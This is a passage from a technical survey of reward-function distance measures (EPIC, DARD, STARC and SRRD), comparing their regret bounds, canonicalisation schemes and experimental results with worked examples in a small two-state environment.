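The EPIC distance can be small despite such a fault, even with complete coverage. Suppose an agent makes a single choice among 1,000 actions, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 1.1 to one action whose true reward is 0. With uniform coverage, the correlation is 0.998 and the EPIC distance is 0.035, almost the same as for the regression reward in PointMaze. But the best policy under the learned reward always takes that action, so its normalised regret is 1. The theorem still holds, but the action makes up only a thousandth of the coverage distribution, so K is 1,000 and the bound is too high to guarantee anything. The distance alone, without K, is not enough to tell whether a reward is safe to optimise.

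Gleave and colleagues conclude that black-box tests, which examine a reward only through its outputs, can predict nothing about transitions they never visit, and this includes the rollout method. The rollout method still has an advantage over a fixed coverage distribution, because training a policy is a search for high learned reward. It therefore tends to lead towards a mirage if there is one, as it did in PointMaze. With a fixed coverage distribution, the tester has to guess where the errors might be.

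*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* recommends a coverage distribution that is broad but limited to plausible transitions. In PointMaze, this required an expert policy trained on the true reward. The expert has to be trained only once, since recordings of it can test any number of learned rewards. But EPIC may still need a trained policy, even though it avoids training policies on the learned rewards.

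### Rewards for impossible transitions

Canonicalisation has its own coverage problem. EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it must compute the reward for moving between any two states, however far apart. A hand-written reward formula can be evaluated on such transitions, but a neural network has been trained only on transitions that occurred, and its output for a robot that jumps across a room in one step may be meaningless.

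In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in two environments, one where an agent avoids bouncing balls and one, Reacher, with a robot arm. They wrote a reward that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward, since no policy can make an impossible transition. Yet in the bouncing-balls environment, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 under random coverage.

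A reward learned by regression had a similar distance there, 0.69, even though policies trained on it also performed well. Training the same kind of network on randomly combined states, like those EPIC averages over, reduced the distance to 0.014. The large distance therefore came from the network's outputs on impossible transitions.

In Reacher, this error put two learned rewards in the wrong order. The preference reward had a smaller EPIC distance than the regression reward (0.165 against 0.182), but policies trained on it had a much lower average return (32.8 against 82.3).

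Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces EPIC's independent next states with predictions from a model of the environment. DARD still cancels out shaping, and it evaluates rewards on transitions close to ones that can happen. It ranked the two Reacher rewards correctly, with distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences, although the gap is too small to indicate how much worse the second reward is. A transition model learned from data gave nearly the same results in most cases.

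To improve on EPIC, DARD requires a transition model and an environment that will not change much, so it gives up EPIC's protection against new environments. DARD also does poorly in PointMaze. When time steps are short and the reward is smooth, transitions near a given state earn almost the same reward, so subtracting their average leaves mostly the learned reward's noise. The choice between EPIC and DARD depends on whether the tester is more worried about a changed environment or about the reward network's outputs outside its training data.

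### EPIC distances in later work

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC to compare a reward learned from video with hand-written rewards for four robot manipulation tasks. Its method had distances of 0.47 to 0.54, against 0.56 to 0.62 for the best competing method on each task. None of these distances is small, since unrelated rewards get 0.71. The state-only AIRL reward in PointMaze, which trained very poor policies, had similar distances, although values from different environments are not strictly comparable.

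A larger test found no useful relation between distance and performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains policies on them and revises the code based on the results. It measures the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward across four methods, ten seeds and five rounds, on ten manipulation tasks and four tasks from another simulator. The generated rewards were much closer to the benchmark's than random rewards were, with distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 on the manipulation tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within each task, however, the distance did not predict the policy's score. The pooled rank correlations between distance and score were −0.08 and +0.08 on the two groups of tasks, whereas a useful measure would have a strongly negative correlation.

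These rewards were already the best of their rounds, which may partly explain the result, because the comparison left out the failures that EPIC detects most easily. Many different rewards can also train a policy that does a task well, and the search did not require the code to resemble the benchmark's reward. The coverage came only from competent policies, much like the expert coverage that made Mirage look almost perfect, and the researchers did not report whether broader coverage would have changed the result.

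## Distances that bound regret from above and below: STARC

EPIC removes scaling and potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's outcomes without changing their average. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), which Skalse and colleagues presented at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, removes all three. Unlike EPIC, it has to use a particular environment's transition probabilities to do this. A STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret in that environment.

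STARC is a family of distances between reward functions. To compute any of these distances, a tester puts both functions into a canonical form, normalises the results and measures how far apart they are.

### Canonicalise

Skalse and colleagues set three conditions for a canonicalisation function c: c must be linear, c(R) may differ from R only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and two rewards must have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only in those ways. EPIC's canonicalisation fails the last condition because two rewards that differ by S′-redistribution usually have different canonical forms.

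The simplest function that meets all three is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The tester picks any fixed policy π and works out V(s), the expected return from each state s when the agent follows π and earns R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. V plays the part of a potential here. Shaping a reward with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), and this change cancels the shaping terms. Averaging over S′ removes any redistribution. The result no longer depends on s′, so a reward for an outcome that never happens has no effect on it. The policy π does not have to be good, and a policy that chooses at random will do, so nobody has to train one.

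In the reliable two-state world, a policy that tosses a coin at every step earns 0.5 per step under the original reward R, so V is 5 in both states and each canonical value is the reward minus 5 plus 4.5. For the shaped reward, with a potential of 10 at y, V is 5 at x and −5 at y. The canonical value of moving from x to y is therefore 10 − 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, the same as under R. For the slip reward, which gives no reward for going from x to y in this world, V is 2.25 at x and 2.75 at y.

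| Action | R | R shaped | Slip reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in x | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.225 |
| Go from x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Stay in y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Go from y | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.725 |

Because π chooses between the two actions with equal probability, the two values in each state add up to zero. Each reward can therefore be described by one number per state, which gives (0.5, 0.5) for R and (0.225, 0.725) for the slip reward. Rewards for this world have eight dimensions, but they can differ in a way that matters in only these two.

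Another choice is the minimal canonicalisation, which picks the shortest of all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove that this canonicalisation exists and is unique if length is the L2 norm (ordinary straight-line length) or a weighted version of it. Rewards that give every policy the same value form a subspace, and the minimal canonicalisation projects R onto the space at right angles to that subspace. In the two-state world, it maps R to −0.525, 0.028, 0.525 and −0.028 for the four rows of the table and zero for every impossible transition. It gives tighter regret bounds than VAL. Skalse and colleagues recommend it for theoretical work but left it out of their experiments because it takes too much computation.

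### Normalise and measure

The tester next divides each canonical form by its length, so that R and 100R become the same. If the canonical form is zero everywhere, the reward gives all policies the same value, and the tester leaves it at zero. Any norm can serve as the length, including the gap between the highest and lowest return, max J − min J. This gap is a norm on canonical forms, because the zero reward is the only canonical form with no gap, but it is not a norm on all rewards, because many nonzero rewards have no gap either.

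For the last step, the tester can use any distance that agrees with a norm up to constant factors, including the angle between the two forms. In their later paper, Skalse and Abate adopt a standard version with the minimal canonicalisation and half the L2 distance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and opposite rewards are a distance of 1 apart.

The next table compares several rewards with R in the reliable world, using VAL and half the L2 distance. The one new candidate adds 10 to R on the impossible transition in which the agent "stays" in x and arrives in y. EPIC uses uniform distributions, as before. The last column gives the worst-case regret, defined below.

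| Candidate | EPIC | STARC (VAL) | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R with the impossible bonus | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Slip reward | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| −0.001R | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the minimal canonicalisation, the slip reward's distance from R would be 0.30 instead of 0.24, and the other rows would stay the same. In the version of the world where "go" slips a fifth of the time, the slip reward's STARC distance from R falls to 0, as it should, because the two rewards are equivalent there.

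### Soundness and completeness

Suppose training on R₂ replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The true reward is R₁. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is the true return lost by changing policy, and the bracket is the range of returns used to normalise regret. If the distance is small, training on R₂ therefore can't reduce the true return by much, whichever policy it starts from and wherever it stops. EPIC's theorem, as Gleave and colleagues stated it, covers only policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards.

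The slip reward shows why this broader standard matters. It has the same best policy as R, so perfect training on it would lose nothing. But "always go" and "get to x and remain" both have a learned return of 0, so a training run can move from the first to the second without lowering the learned return. Under R, that move lowers the return by 5 out of a possible 10. No other change causes a larger loss under R without lowering the learned return, so the worst-case normalised regret is 0.5.

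Soundness by itself is easy to achieve. A distance that is 1 for any two rewards that differ at all is sound, because normalised regret never exceeds 1, but it would put R and 100R as far apart as R and −R. Skalse and colleagues therefore also ask for completeness. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

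J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

They add that two rewards must be at distance zero if each gives all policies the same value. A large complete distance means that some way of training on R₂ would really do damage. (A distance that is always zero is complete, and just as useless as the sound one.)

The two main theorems prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. They assume that the sets of states and actions are finite and that every state is reachable. U and L depend on the environment. The theorems imply that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

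Any two sound and complete pseudometrics agree up to constant factors. Let W be the worst-case normalised regret between two rewards. If d is complete, L × d ≤ W. If another distance d′ is sound, W ≤ U′ × d′. So d ≤ (U′/L) × d′, and if both distances are sound and complete, the same argument gives a bound in the other direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That is right about which rewards count as equivalent and how fast regret shrinks with distance, but it does not settle the constants. Two STARC distances can differ by a factor of several on the same pair of rewards, and they can rank two candidates in opposite orders.

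### Why regret follows an angle

The theorems use occupancy measures, which are a policy's discounted transition counts. The policy's value is a linear function of these counts. The next table lists the counts for the reliable two-state world, where only four transitions occur.

| Policy | Stay in x | Go from x | Stay in y | Go from y | Value under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get to y and remain | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 10 |
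| Always stay | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always go | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Get to x and remain | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The entries in each row add up to 10, the discounted number of steps. As points, the four rows lie in a plane and form the corners of a kite. "Get to y and remain" and "get to x and remain" are the ends of its long axis, 13.5 units apart. "Always go" is far out on one side of the axis, and "always stay" is just off it on the other. All other policies are inside the kite or on its edge. In general, the occupancy measures of all policies fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions.

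A reward projects onto this plane as an arrow. Value rises in the direction of the arrow and stays constant along lines perpendicular to it. The arrow for R runs exactly along the long axis, from the worst policy to the best. The arrow for the slip reward tilts 35 degrees away from "always go", so "always go" and "get to x and remain" lie on the same perpendicular line and have equal value under that reward.

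Now let θ be the angle between the arrows of two rewards, and suppose it is at most 90 degrees. A change of policy is a step from one point of the polytope to another. If the step does not lower the second reward, the most it can cost under the first is

length of the first arrow × length of the step × sin θ.

No step is longer than the polytope is wide, which limits regret from above. Skalse and colleagues get the lower limit from the fact that the polytope contains a ball. Whatever the direction of the second arrow, the second reward is constant along some diameter of the ball, so a step of that length is always possible. When the angle between the arrows is above 90 degrees, the loss is greater, because a step straight down the first arrow no longer lowers the second reward.

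For the slip reward, the arrow of R has length 0.74, sin θ is 0.58, the kite is 13.5 wide, and the largest circle inside it is 7.3 across. The formula gives bounds of 3.1 and 5.8 on the worst-case loss, or 0.31 and 0.58 of the range. The actual worst-case loss is 0.5 of the range.

Different canonicalisations and norms stretch the space and so change the angles in it, but they never change whether an angle is zero. This is why all STARC distances agree up to constant factors.

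The published proof of the upper bound uses algebra instead. If the normalised forms of two rewards are close, every policy has nearly the same value under both, so a policy change that raises value under one can lower it under the other by at most twice the difference. The proof then converts this bound to the units of R₁ by multiplying by the length of R₁'s canonical form. The last step, which fails for EPIC, is that this length is at most a constant times the range of returns, because both are norms on the same finite-dimensional space.

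### The case against EPIC

EPIC's canonical form still contains everything that S′-redistribution can change. A reward's canonical form can therefore have a large norm even when all policies get the same, or nearly the same, return.

Suppose we add 100 to both R and −R for the impossible transition from x to y by "staying". In the reliable world, the two new rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders, and training on either produces the worst policy for the other. But the bonus dominates both canonical forms, so they correlate almost perfectly, and the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.018, while the STARC distance is 1.

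The theorem of Gleave and colleagues still holds for this pair, bounding regret by 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ). But the bonus has raised ‖R‖, the root-mean-square size of the reward, to about 36. With K = 8, the bound is roughly 800, while the true regret and the range of returns are both 10. A larger bonus would reduce the distance D further but raise ‖R‖ in proportion, so the bound would not change.

Skalse and colleagues accept this kind of bound and extend it to every pair of policies, not only optimal ones, with a single constant that works for all transition probabilities. But they object to measuring regret against ‖R‖. A user can learn little from a loss of 10 without knowing how much there was to lose, which can't be determined from ‖R‖. When regret is measured against the range of returns, EPIC is unsound in every environment. Nyanhongo and colleagues later proved a bound for SRRD, a distance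 for sparse samples of transitions. Their proof follows EPIC's, and their bound also depends on the size of the reward.

A learned reward can correlate closely with the true reward and still be wrong about everything the agent can influence. This can happen in a task where most of the reward depends on events outside the agent's control, such as the weather, if the learned reward is accurate for those events. Such a task is more plausible than the contrived case of two rewards that share an enormous value on a transition that never happens.

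The bonus of 10 in the table above shows how EPIC's lack of a lower bound can mislead a tester. The bonus changes no policy's value, yet it gives the reward an EPIC distance of 0.63, not far from the 0.71 of an unrelated reward. A tester who rejected rewards at that distance would have rejected a perfect one.

### EPIC's answer

The example with the bonus of 10 also supports Gleave and colleagues' reason for ignoring transition probabilities, which is that impossible transitions may become possible in use. If "stay" in x drifts to y a fifth of the time, each "stay" in x earns 2.2 on average under the reward with the bonus, while a step spent in y earns 1. The best policy for that reward goes to x, chooses "stay" there and returns whenever it drifts away. Under R this is the worst policy in the new world, with a normalised regret of 1. A tester who had computed STARC in the reliable world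 would have found a distance of 0.

Skalse and colleagues reply that the tester should then use the transition probabilities of the environment in which the policy will run. With the drift included, the VAL distance between the two rewards is 0.89. This is a good answer when the tester knows that environment or can sample from it, but it does not help with unexpected changes. With a bonus of 1,000, a drift of only 1% is enough to make the worst policy look best. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change to the transition probabilities, however slight, rewards that used to be equivalent can be at the maximum STARC distance. In almost all environments, this is also true after a change of discount.

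EPIC's defence does not cover every case. The two rewards in the first section that swap their values for two outcomes of one action rank policies the same way in every environment, so no change to the transition probabilities could make their difference matter. Yet if the action is "go" in x and the values are 1 and 0.1, EPIC puts the two rewards 0.70 apart, almost as far as unrelated ones. EPIC treats rewards as equivalent only if they differ just by scaling and shaping, which is a stricter condition than ranking policies the same way in every environment. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards meet this condition exactly when they agree on every choice between lotteries over whole trajectories. Some of those lotteries can't arise in any Markov decision process, but they could arise in a world where the outcome of an action depends on what happened earlier, since an agent could then choose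 between the two outcomes.

A tester who plans to train and use a policy in one known environment has little reason to prefer EPIC. EPIC offers some protection when the environment is unknown, but a small EPIC distance means little unless ‖R‖ is also small relative to the returns at stake.

### A test on random environments

Skalse and colleagues also tested how closely the various distances follow regret in practice. They generated 192 environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95, in which each action leads to about five possible next states. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, some of them sparse, rescaled, shifted or shaped. Because two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, they moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first with the reward at each step, for a total of 49,152 comparisons.

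For each one, they computed an optimal policy for each of the two rewards, estimated the normalised regret of using each policy under the other reward, and averaged the two results. They then correlated this regret with 223 pseudometrics, one of which was the regret itself. The others combined six canonical forms with different norms for normalising and for measuring. The table gives results for no canonicalisation, EPIC, DARD (a variant of EPIC that uses the transition probabilities), VAL, and VAL without the averaging over next states. It leaves out the sixth form, which they combined with fewer norms. The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares.

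| Canonical form | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Range over all norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | −0.048 to 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.052 to 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.095 to 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.800 | −0.044 to 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 to 0.873 |

EPIC and DARD use L2 in their original forms, so the fairest comparison is between EPIC's correlation of 0.778, DARD's 0.782 and VAL's 0.856. VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, including those that skip normalisation. Skipping normalisation worked badly with every canonical form, and no distance without it reached a correlation above 0.333.

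The best result, 0.876, came from VAL without averaging, combined with a norm that weights transitions by their probability. This combination is not a STARC distance. The norm ignores impossible transitions and nearly ignores very unlikely ones, which Skalse and colleagues think may have much the same effect as removing S′-redistribution. Weighted L2 norms for both steps also raise EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.823, more than halfway to VAL's 0.856.

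VAL's clearer advantage is that the choice of norm matters less. For each of the other four forms in the table, the worst combination ignores impossible transitions when normalising but counts them when measuring, so values that don't affect behaviour can dominate the distance. VAL has no separate values for impossible transitions. Its correlations still range from 0.707 to 0.873, even though all of these distances are sound and complete and therefore equivalent up to constants. Despite the uniqueness theorem, the tester has to choose among them, and L1 is the best-supported choice so far.

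These correlations support using VAL instead of EPIC for a first screening of rewards in an environment whose transitions the tester can sample, but they are too weak to predict the regret of an individual reward accurately. A straight-line prediction of regret from distance would have a typical error of 52% of the overall spread in regret with VAL and L2, and 63% with EPIC.

Part of the remaining error arises because the experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, while STARC limits the damage from any change of policy. The slip reward would have zero regret in this test, so its VAL distance of 0.24 would look like a mistake. The optimal policies were also computed exactly, so the correlations don't show whether a learning algorithm could train on a given reward.

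The choice of rewards may matter more, because the differences between them were random, whereas a reward learning algorithm makes systematic errors, often in situations where it has little data. The comparisons also ranged from near-identical rewards to unrelated ones. A correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence of a correlation among candidates that are all fairly good, and in the study of iterative reward design, EPIC distances had almost no relation to performance within a task. If three learned rewards are at VAL distances of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.9 from the true one, a tester can reasonably drop the last without training a policy on it, but still needs training runs to choose between the other two.

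## How tight the bounds are and what computing them requires

A regret bound can replace a training run only if it guarantees an acceptable loss at the distances that learned rewards reach. The best learned reward in PointMaze had an EPIC distance of 0.026 to 0.036 from the true reward. At that distance, EPIC's published bound guarantees nothing, even in a two-state environment.

### EPIC's bound in numbers

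The bound on regret is 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance. In the two-state world, with uniform coverage of all eight conceivable transitions, K is 8 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10. Half of the transitions earn 1 and the others earn 0, so the root-mean-square reward ‖R‖ is about 0.71. Regret is therefore at most 905 × D. Returns in this world range from 0 to 10, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.011, which requires a correlation above 0.9997. The bound guarantees a normalised regret below 0.1 only when D is below 0.0011.

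The right value of ‖R‖ here is 0.71, because in the proof Gleave and colleagues take every norm as an average over the coverage distribution. The theorem's statement writes the norm with a subscript 2, which usually means ordinary straight-line length. That length is 2 for this reward, and using it would give 2,560 × D.

The bound loosens quickly as the world grows. A 3 by 3 grid with four moves and the option to stay has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 conceivable transitions, so K can reach 405. If each step that ends in the goal cell earns a reward of 1, a ninth of the transitions are rewarded and ‖R‖ is 1/3. With a discount of 0.99, regret is then at most 216,000 × D. Returns range from 0 to about 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.0005. When Gleave and colleagues ran the precise version of EPIC in PointMass, the 95% intervals were 0.002 wide on average, too wide to confirm a distance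 that small.

A tester can avoid some of this looseness. The proof replaces the length of the canonical form with 4‖R‖, which is 2.83 in the two-state world. The canonical values there are all 0.5 or −0.5, and the tester can calculate their standard deviation, 0.5, and use it instead of 2.83. The tester can also cover only the transitions that can happen, which lowers K.

| World | Transitions covered | K | Regret is at most | Informative when D is below |
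|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, published bound | 8 conceivable | 8 | 905 × D | 0.011 |
| Two states, sharper bound | 4 possible | 4 | 80 × D | 0.125 |
| 3 by 3 grid, published bound | 405 conceivable | 405 | 216,000 × D | 0.0005 |
| 3 by 3 grid, sharper bound | 45 possible | 45 | 5,700 × D | 0.018 |

At a distance of 0.036, the sharper bound guarantees a normalised regret of at most 0.29 in the two-state world but still guarantees nothing in the grid. The lower K, however, is valid only where no other transitions occur, so the tester loses the guarantee for untested environments, which was EPIC's main advantage.

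The two-state world is small enough to compare the bound with the actual regret. With uniform coverage of the eight transitions, every reward at an EPIC distance below 0.16 from R has the same best policy as R in the reliable world, so its regret is zero. At 0.16, "always go" can tie with the best policy, for a regret of 5, while the published bound is 145. The worst policy can become optimal only at distances of 0.31 or more. Some of this gap is to be expected because the theorem has to hold for all transition probabilities, including those where the agent's actions hardly matter and a much smaller change to the reward can reverse which action is best.

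For continuous tasks such as PointMaze, the bound can also be large even when D is zero, because its term for the mismatch between the coverage distribution and the optimal policies' transitions does not shrink with D. Another theorem in the same paper shows that regret goes to zero with D if coverage is complete, but it gives no rate, so a tester cannot use it to accept a reward at any particular distance.

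### STARC's missing constants

Skalse and colleagues' definitions of soundness and completeness require only that the constants U and L exist. Without the values of these constants, a tester can't convert a STARC distance into a maximum loss.

The two-state world has only four deterministic policies, so one can work out the constants. With VAL and half the L2 distance, the worst-case normalised regret is always between 1 and 2.43 times the distance. STARC's guarantee is tight enough to use in this world, because a distance below 0.041 ensures a normalised regret below 0.1, whichever policy training starts from and wherever it stops. EPIC's published bound needs a distance below 0.0011 to guarantee the same regret, and it covers only optimal policies.

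The bound can be far weaker in other environments. Suppose an agent meets a common situation 999 times in 1,000 and a rare one otherwise, and chooses between two actions in each. The true reward depends only on the rare choice. The learned reward also gives the common choice just over 0.1% of the weight of the rare one. The STARC distance between the two rewards is only 0.0005. Yet changing the policy to improve the common choice and worsen the rare one does not lower the learned return, and it has a normalised regret of 1. So U is at least 2,000 in this environment, and a distance of 0.01 guarantees nothing.

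Rarity weakens EPIC's bound and the bound from held-out error in the same way. Finding U exactly in a large environment would require searching over all rewards and all pairs of policies, which is harder than finding one good policy.

### When rewards are known only on recorded transitions

The distances also need data that a tester may not have. A tester can query a learned reward on all the transitions that EPIC averages over, but the true reward may be available only as labels on recorded steps. Nyanhongo and colleagues call this shortage transition sparsity. It can arise because too few transitions were sampled or because most transitions are impossible. A 10 by 10 grid with four moves, for example, has 40,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make at most 400 of them.

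When transitions are missing from the data, shaping no longer cancels, because EPIC's sampling scheme adds up the rewards it finds but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. In the two-state world, suppose the data contain only the four possible transitions. With a potential of 10 at y, the shaped reward is 10 for "go" from x and 0 for "stay". Dividing the sum by four gives an average of 2.5 for leaving x instead of the correct 5. The same error affects the other averages, and the EPIC distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0.36 instead of 0, only slightly below the 0.38 it would be without canonicalisation.

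Nyanhongo and colleagues measured this effect in a world with eight states and one action. They added random shaping to a constant reward and calculated the canonical value of one transition 1,000 times. The value should always be the same. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, but rose to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

A canonical form for sparse data has to account for where each state leads. Dividing by the number of recorded transitions would solve the problem in the two-state world, where both states lead to the same places, but not in a grid, because neighbouring cells have different neighbours and the potentials of those neighbours do not cancel.

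### DARD and its critics

DARD, the distance that Wulfe and colleagues propose, does this with a transition model. Its canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping cancels as in EPIC, but now S′ and S″ can have different distributions. The second and third terms use only transitions that can happen.

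The last term, however, pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the agent may be unable to move between them. If the agent steps one cell to the right, the cell to the left of its starting point and the cell to the right of its destination are three steps apart. EPIC can pair cells that are much farther apart, such as opposite corners of a 10 by 10 grid, which are 18 steps apart. Wulfe and colleagues defend the remaining impossible transitions as at least close to possible ones. Their results partly support this, since DARD did better than EPIC in Reacher but poorly in PointMaze.

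Skalse and colleagues object that Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD, and they show that DARD is neither sound nor complete by STARC's standards. DARD uses the transition probabilities but does not remove S′-redistribution. So in the world where "go" from x slips a fifth of the time, it gives the slip reward and R different canonical forms, although the two rewards rank all policies alike. A tester who already has a transition model could remove that difference too by averaging over next states, as VAL does. DARD's remaining advantage over VAL is that it needs no value function.

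### SRRD

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which builds its averages from transitions that follow one another in the data. It starts with a form like DARD's, but the last term averages over the whole sample instead of the neighbourhood of s and s′:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

Here S₁ stands for the states that follow s′ and S₂ for those that follow s. S₃ covers all starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. Shaping does not cancel in this form. It leaves

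E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂)].

To remove these potentials, SRRD adds one more reward term starting from each of the four sets:

E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. Each added term cancels one leftover potential but introduces the potential of S₅ or S₆. These new potentials also cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All but the last two terms use transitions that follow the dynamics. The last two may need transitions that weren't recorded, but at least some will be in the data, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

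The theoretical case for SRRD is weaker than its bound suggests, because its advantage over DARD comes from dividing by a larger number. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that the relative shaping error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. They define this error as the leftover shaping divided by the product of Z and the number of terms in the canonical form, which is eight for SRRD and four for the others. The bounds therefore allow leftover shaping of 8M/3 for both SRRD and DARD, and 4M for EPIC. The theorem also assumes that the data contain nearly all the transitions that follow the dynamics.

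The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself, so the correct distance was always 0. They used a grid and a bouncing-balls world, both 20 by 20, with shaping between one and five times as large as the reward. They sampled the two rewards separately, using 1 to 2,000 rollouts of a random policy, and averaged 200 trials at each sample size. SRRD approached 0 with the least data, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, coverage stayed below 10% at every sample size, and EPIC was barely better than a plain correlation of the raw rewards, as in the two-state calculation.

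A distance that was always 0 would have scored best on that test, so the researchers ran a second experiment to check whether SRRD can also tell rewards apart. It used seven domains, including the StarCraft II video game, robot manipulation and hospital records. For each domain, they took rewards associated with the behaviour of several agents, labelled some by agent and had a nearest-neighbour classifier identify the agent behind each of the others. The classifier finds the closest labelled rewards and picks the most common label among them. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the seven domains.

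| Source of the rewards | Raw correlation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written or game score | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 63.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| Adversarial IRL | 71.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Preferential-trajectory IRL | 69.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |

SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source. The gains are consistent but modest. Nobody trained new policies on these rewards to compare their returns, so the experiment did not test whether a small distance predicts a good policy. SRRD is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing rewards on sparse records, but there is little evidence yet that it could replace a policy test.

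DARD and SRRD also need more computation than EPIC. With 4,096 samples in each batch, EPIC's sampling scheme evaluates a reward on about 17 million combinations. For DARD and SRRD, the number grows with the cube of the batch size, to about 69 billion. Staying within 17 million would limit their batches to 256 samples.

### Is evaluating a policy as costly as training one?

VAL avoids averaging over arbitrary pairs of states, but it needs the value function of some policy for each reward. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider this a step backwards and "somewhat contradictory" in a method meant to avoid policy learning. They argue that computing a value function is an iterative process that can take about as much work as computing an optimal policy. In large environments, it requires training a neural network to approximate the function.

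They are right about small environments, where a tester can usually compute the optimal policy and measure regret directly. In larger environments, VAL has the advantage because it evaluates one fixed policy instead of optimising one. The tester can record that policy's behaviour once and reuse the recordings for every reward. Training requires new data each time the policy changes, and it can get stuck on a poor policy, which can't happen in policy evaluation.

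The recordings can still require many simulated steps. With a discount of 0.99, rewards keep more than 1% of their weight for about 460 steps. If a tester checks 4,096 transitions and estimates the value of both states in each from one rollout of that length per state, the rollouts take about 3.8 million simulated steps, nearly as many as four of the PPO runs in PointMass. That is reasonable when there are dozens of rewards to compare, but one rollout per state gives a very noisy estimate. Fitting a network needs fewer steps because it shares information between states, but it introduces approximation errors.

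If the estimated value of each state s is wrong by e(s), the canonical reward contains an extra term, γe(s′) − e(s). This term has the form of potential shaping, which VAL is supposed to remove. The errors differ from one reward to another, so two equivalent rewards no longer have the same canonical form, and this affects the distance between them.

### The Reacher estimates

Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, which has 11 continuous state variables and 2 continuous action variables. They compared the true reward with four others, using the L2 norm for both normalisation and distance. Without the factor of a half, this distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

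| Reward compared with the true one | Correct distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | Not known | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but an equivalent reward is nearly halfway along the scale. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always increases the estimated distance because computing it involves adding up absolute values. This explanation fits the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical forms would explain both, because it weakens their correlation and so moves every distance towards 1.41. The estimate of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 instead of 1, and the estimate of 1.71 corresponds to −0.46 instead of −1. Errors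 in the value functions could plausibly cause this noise.

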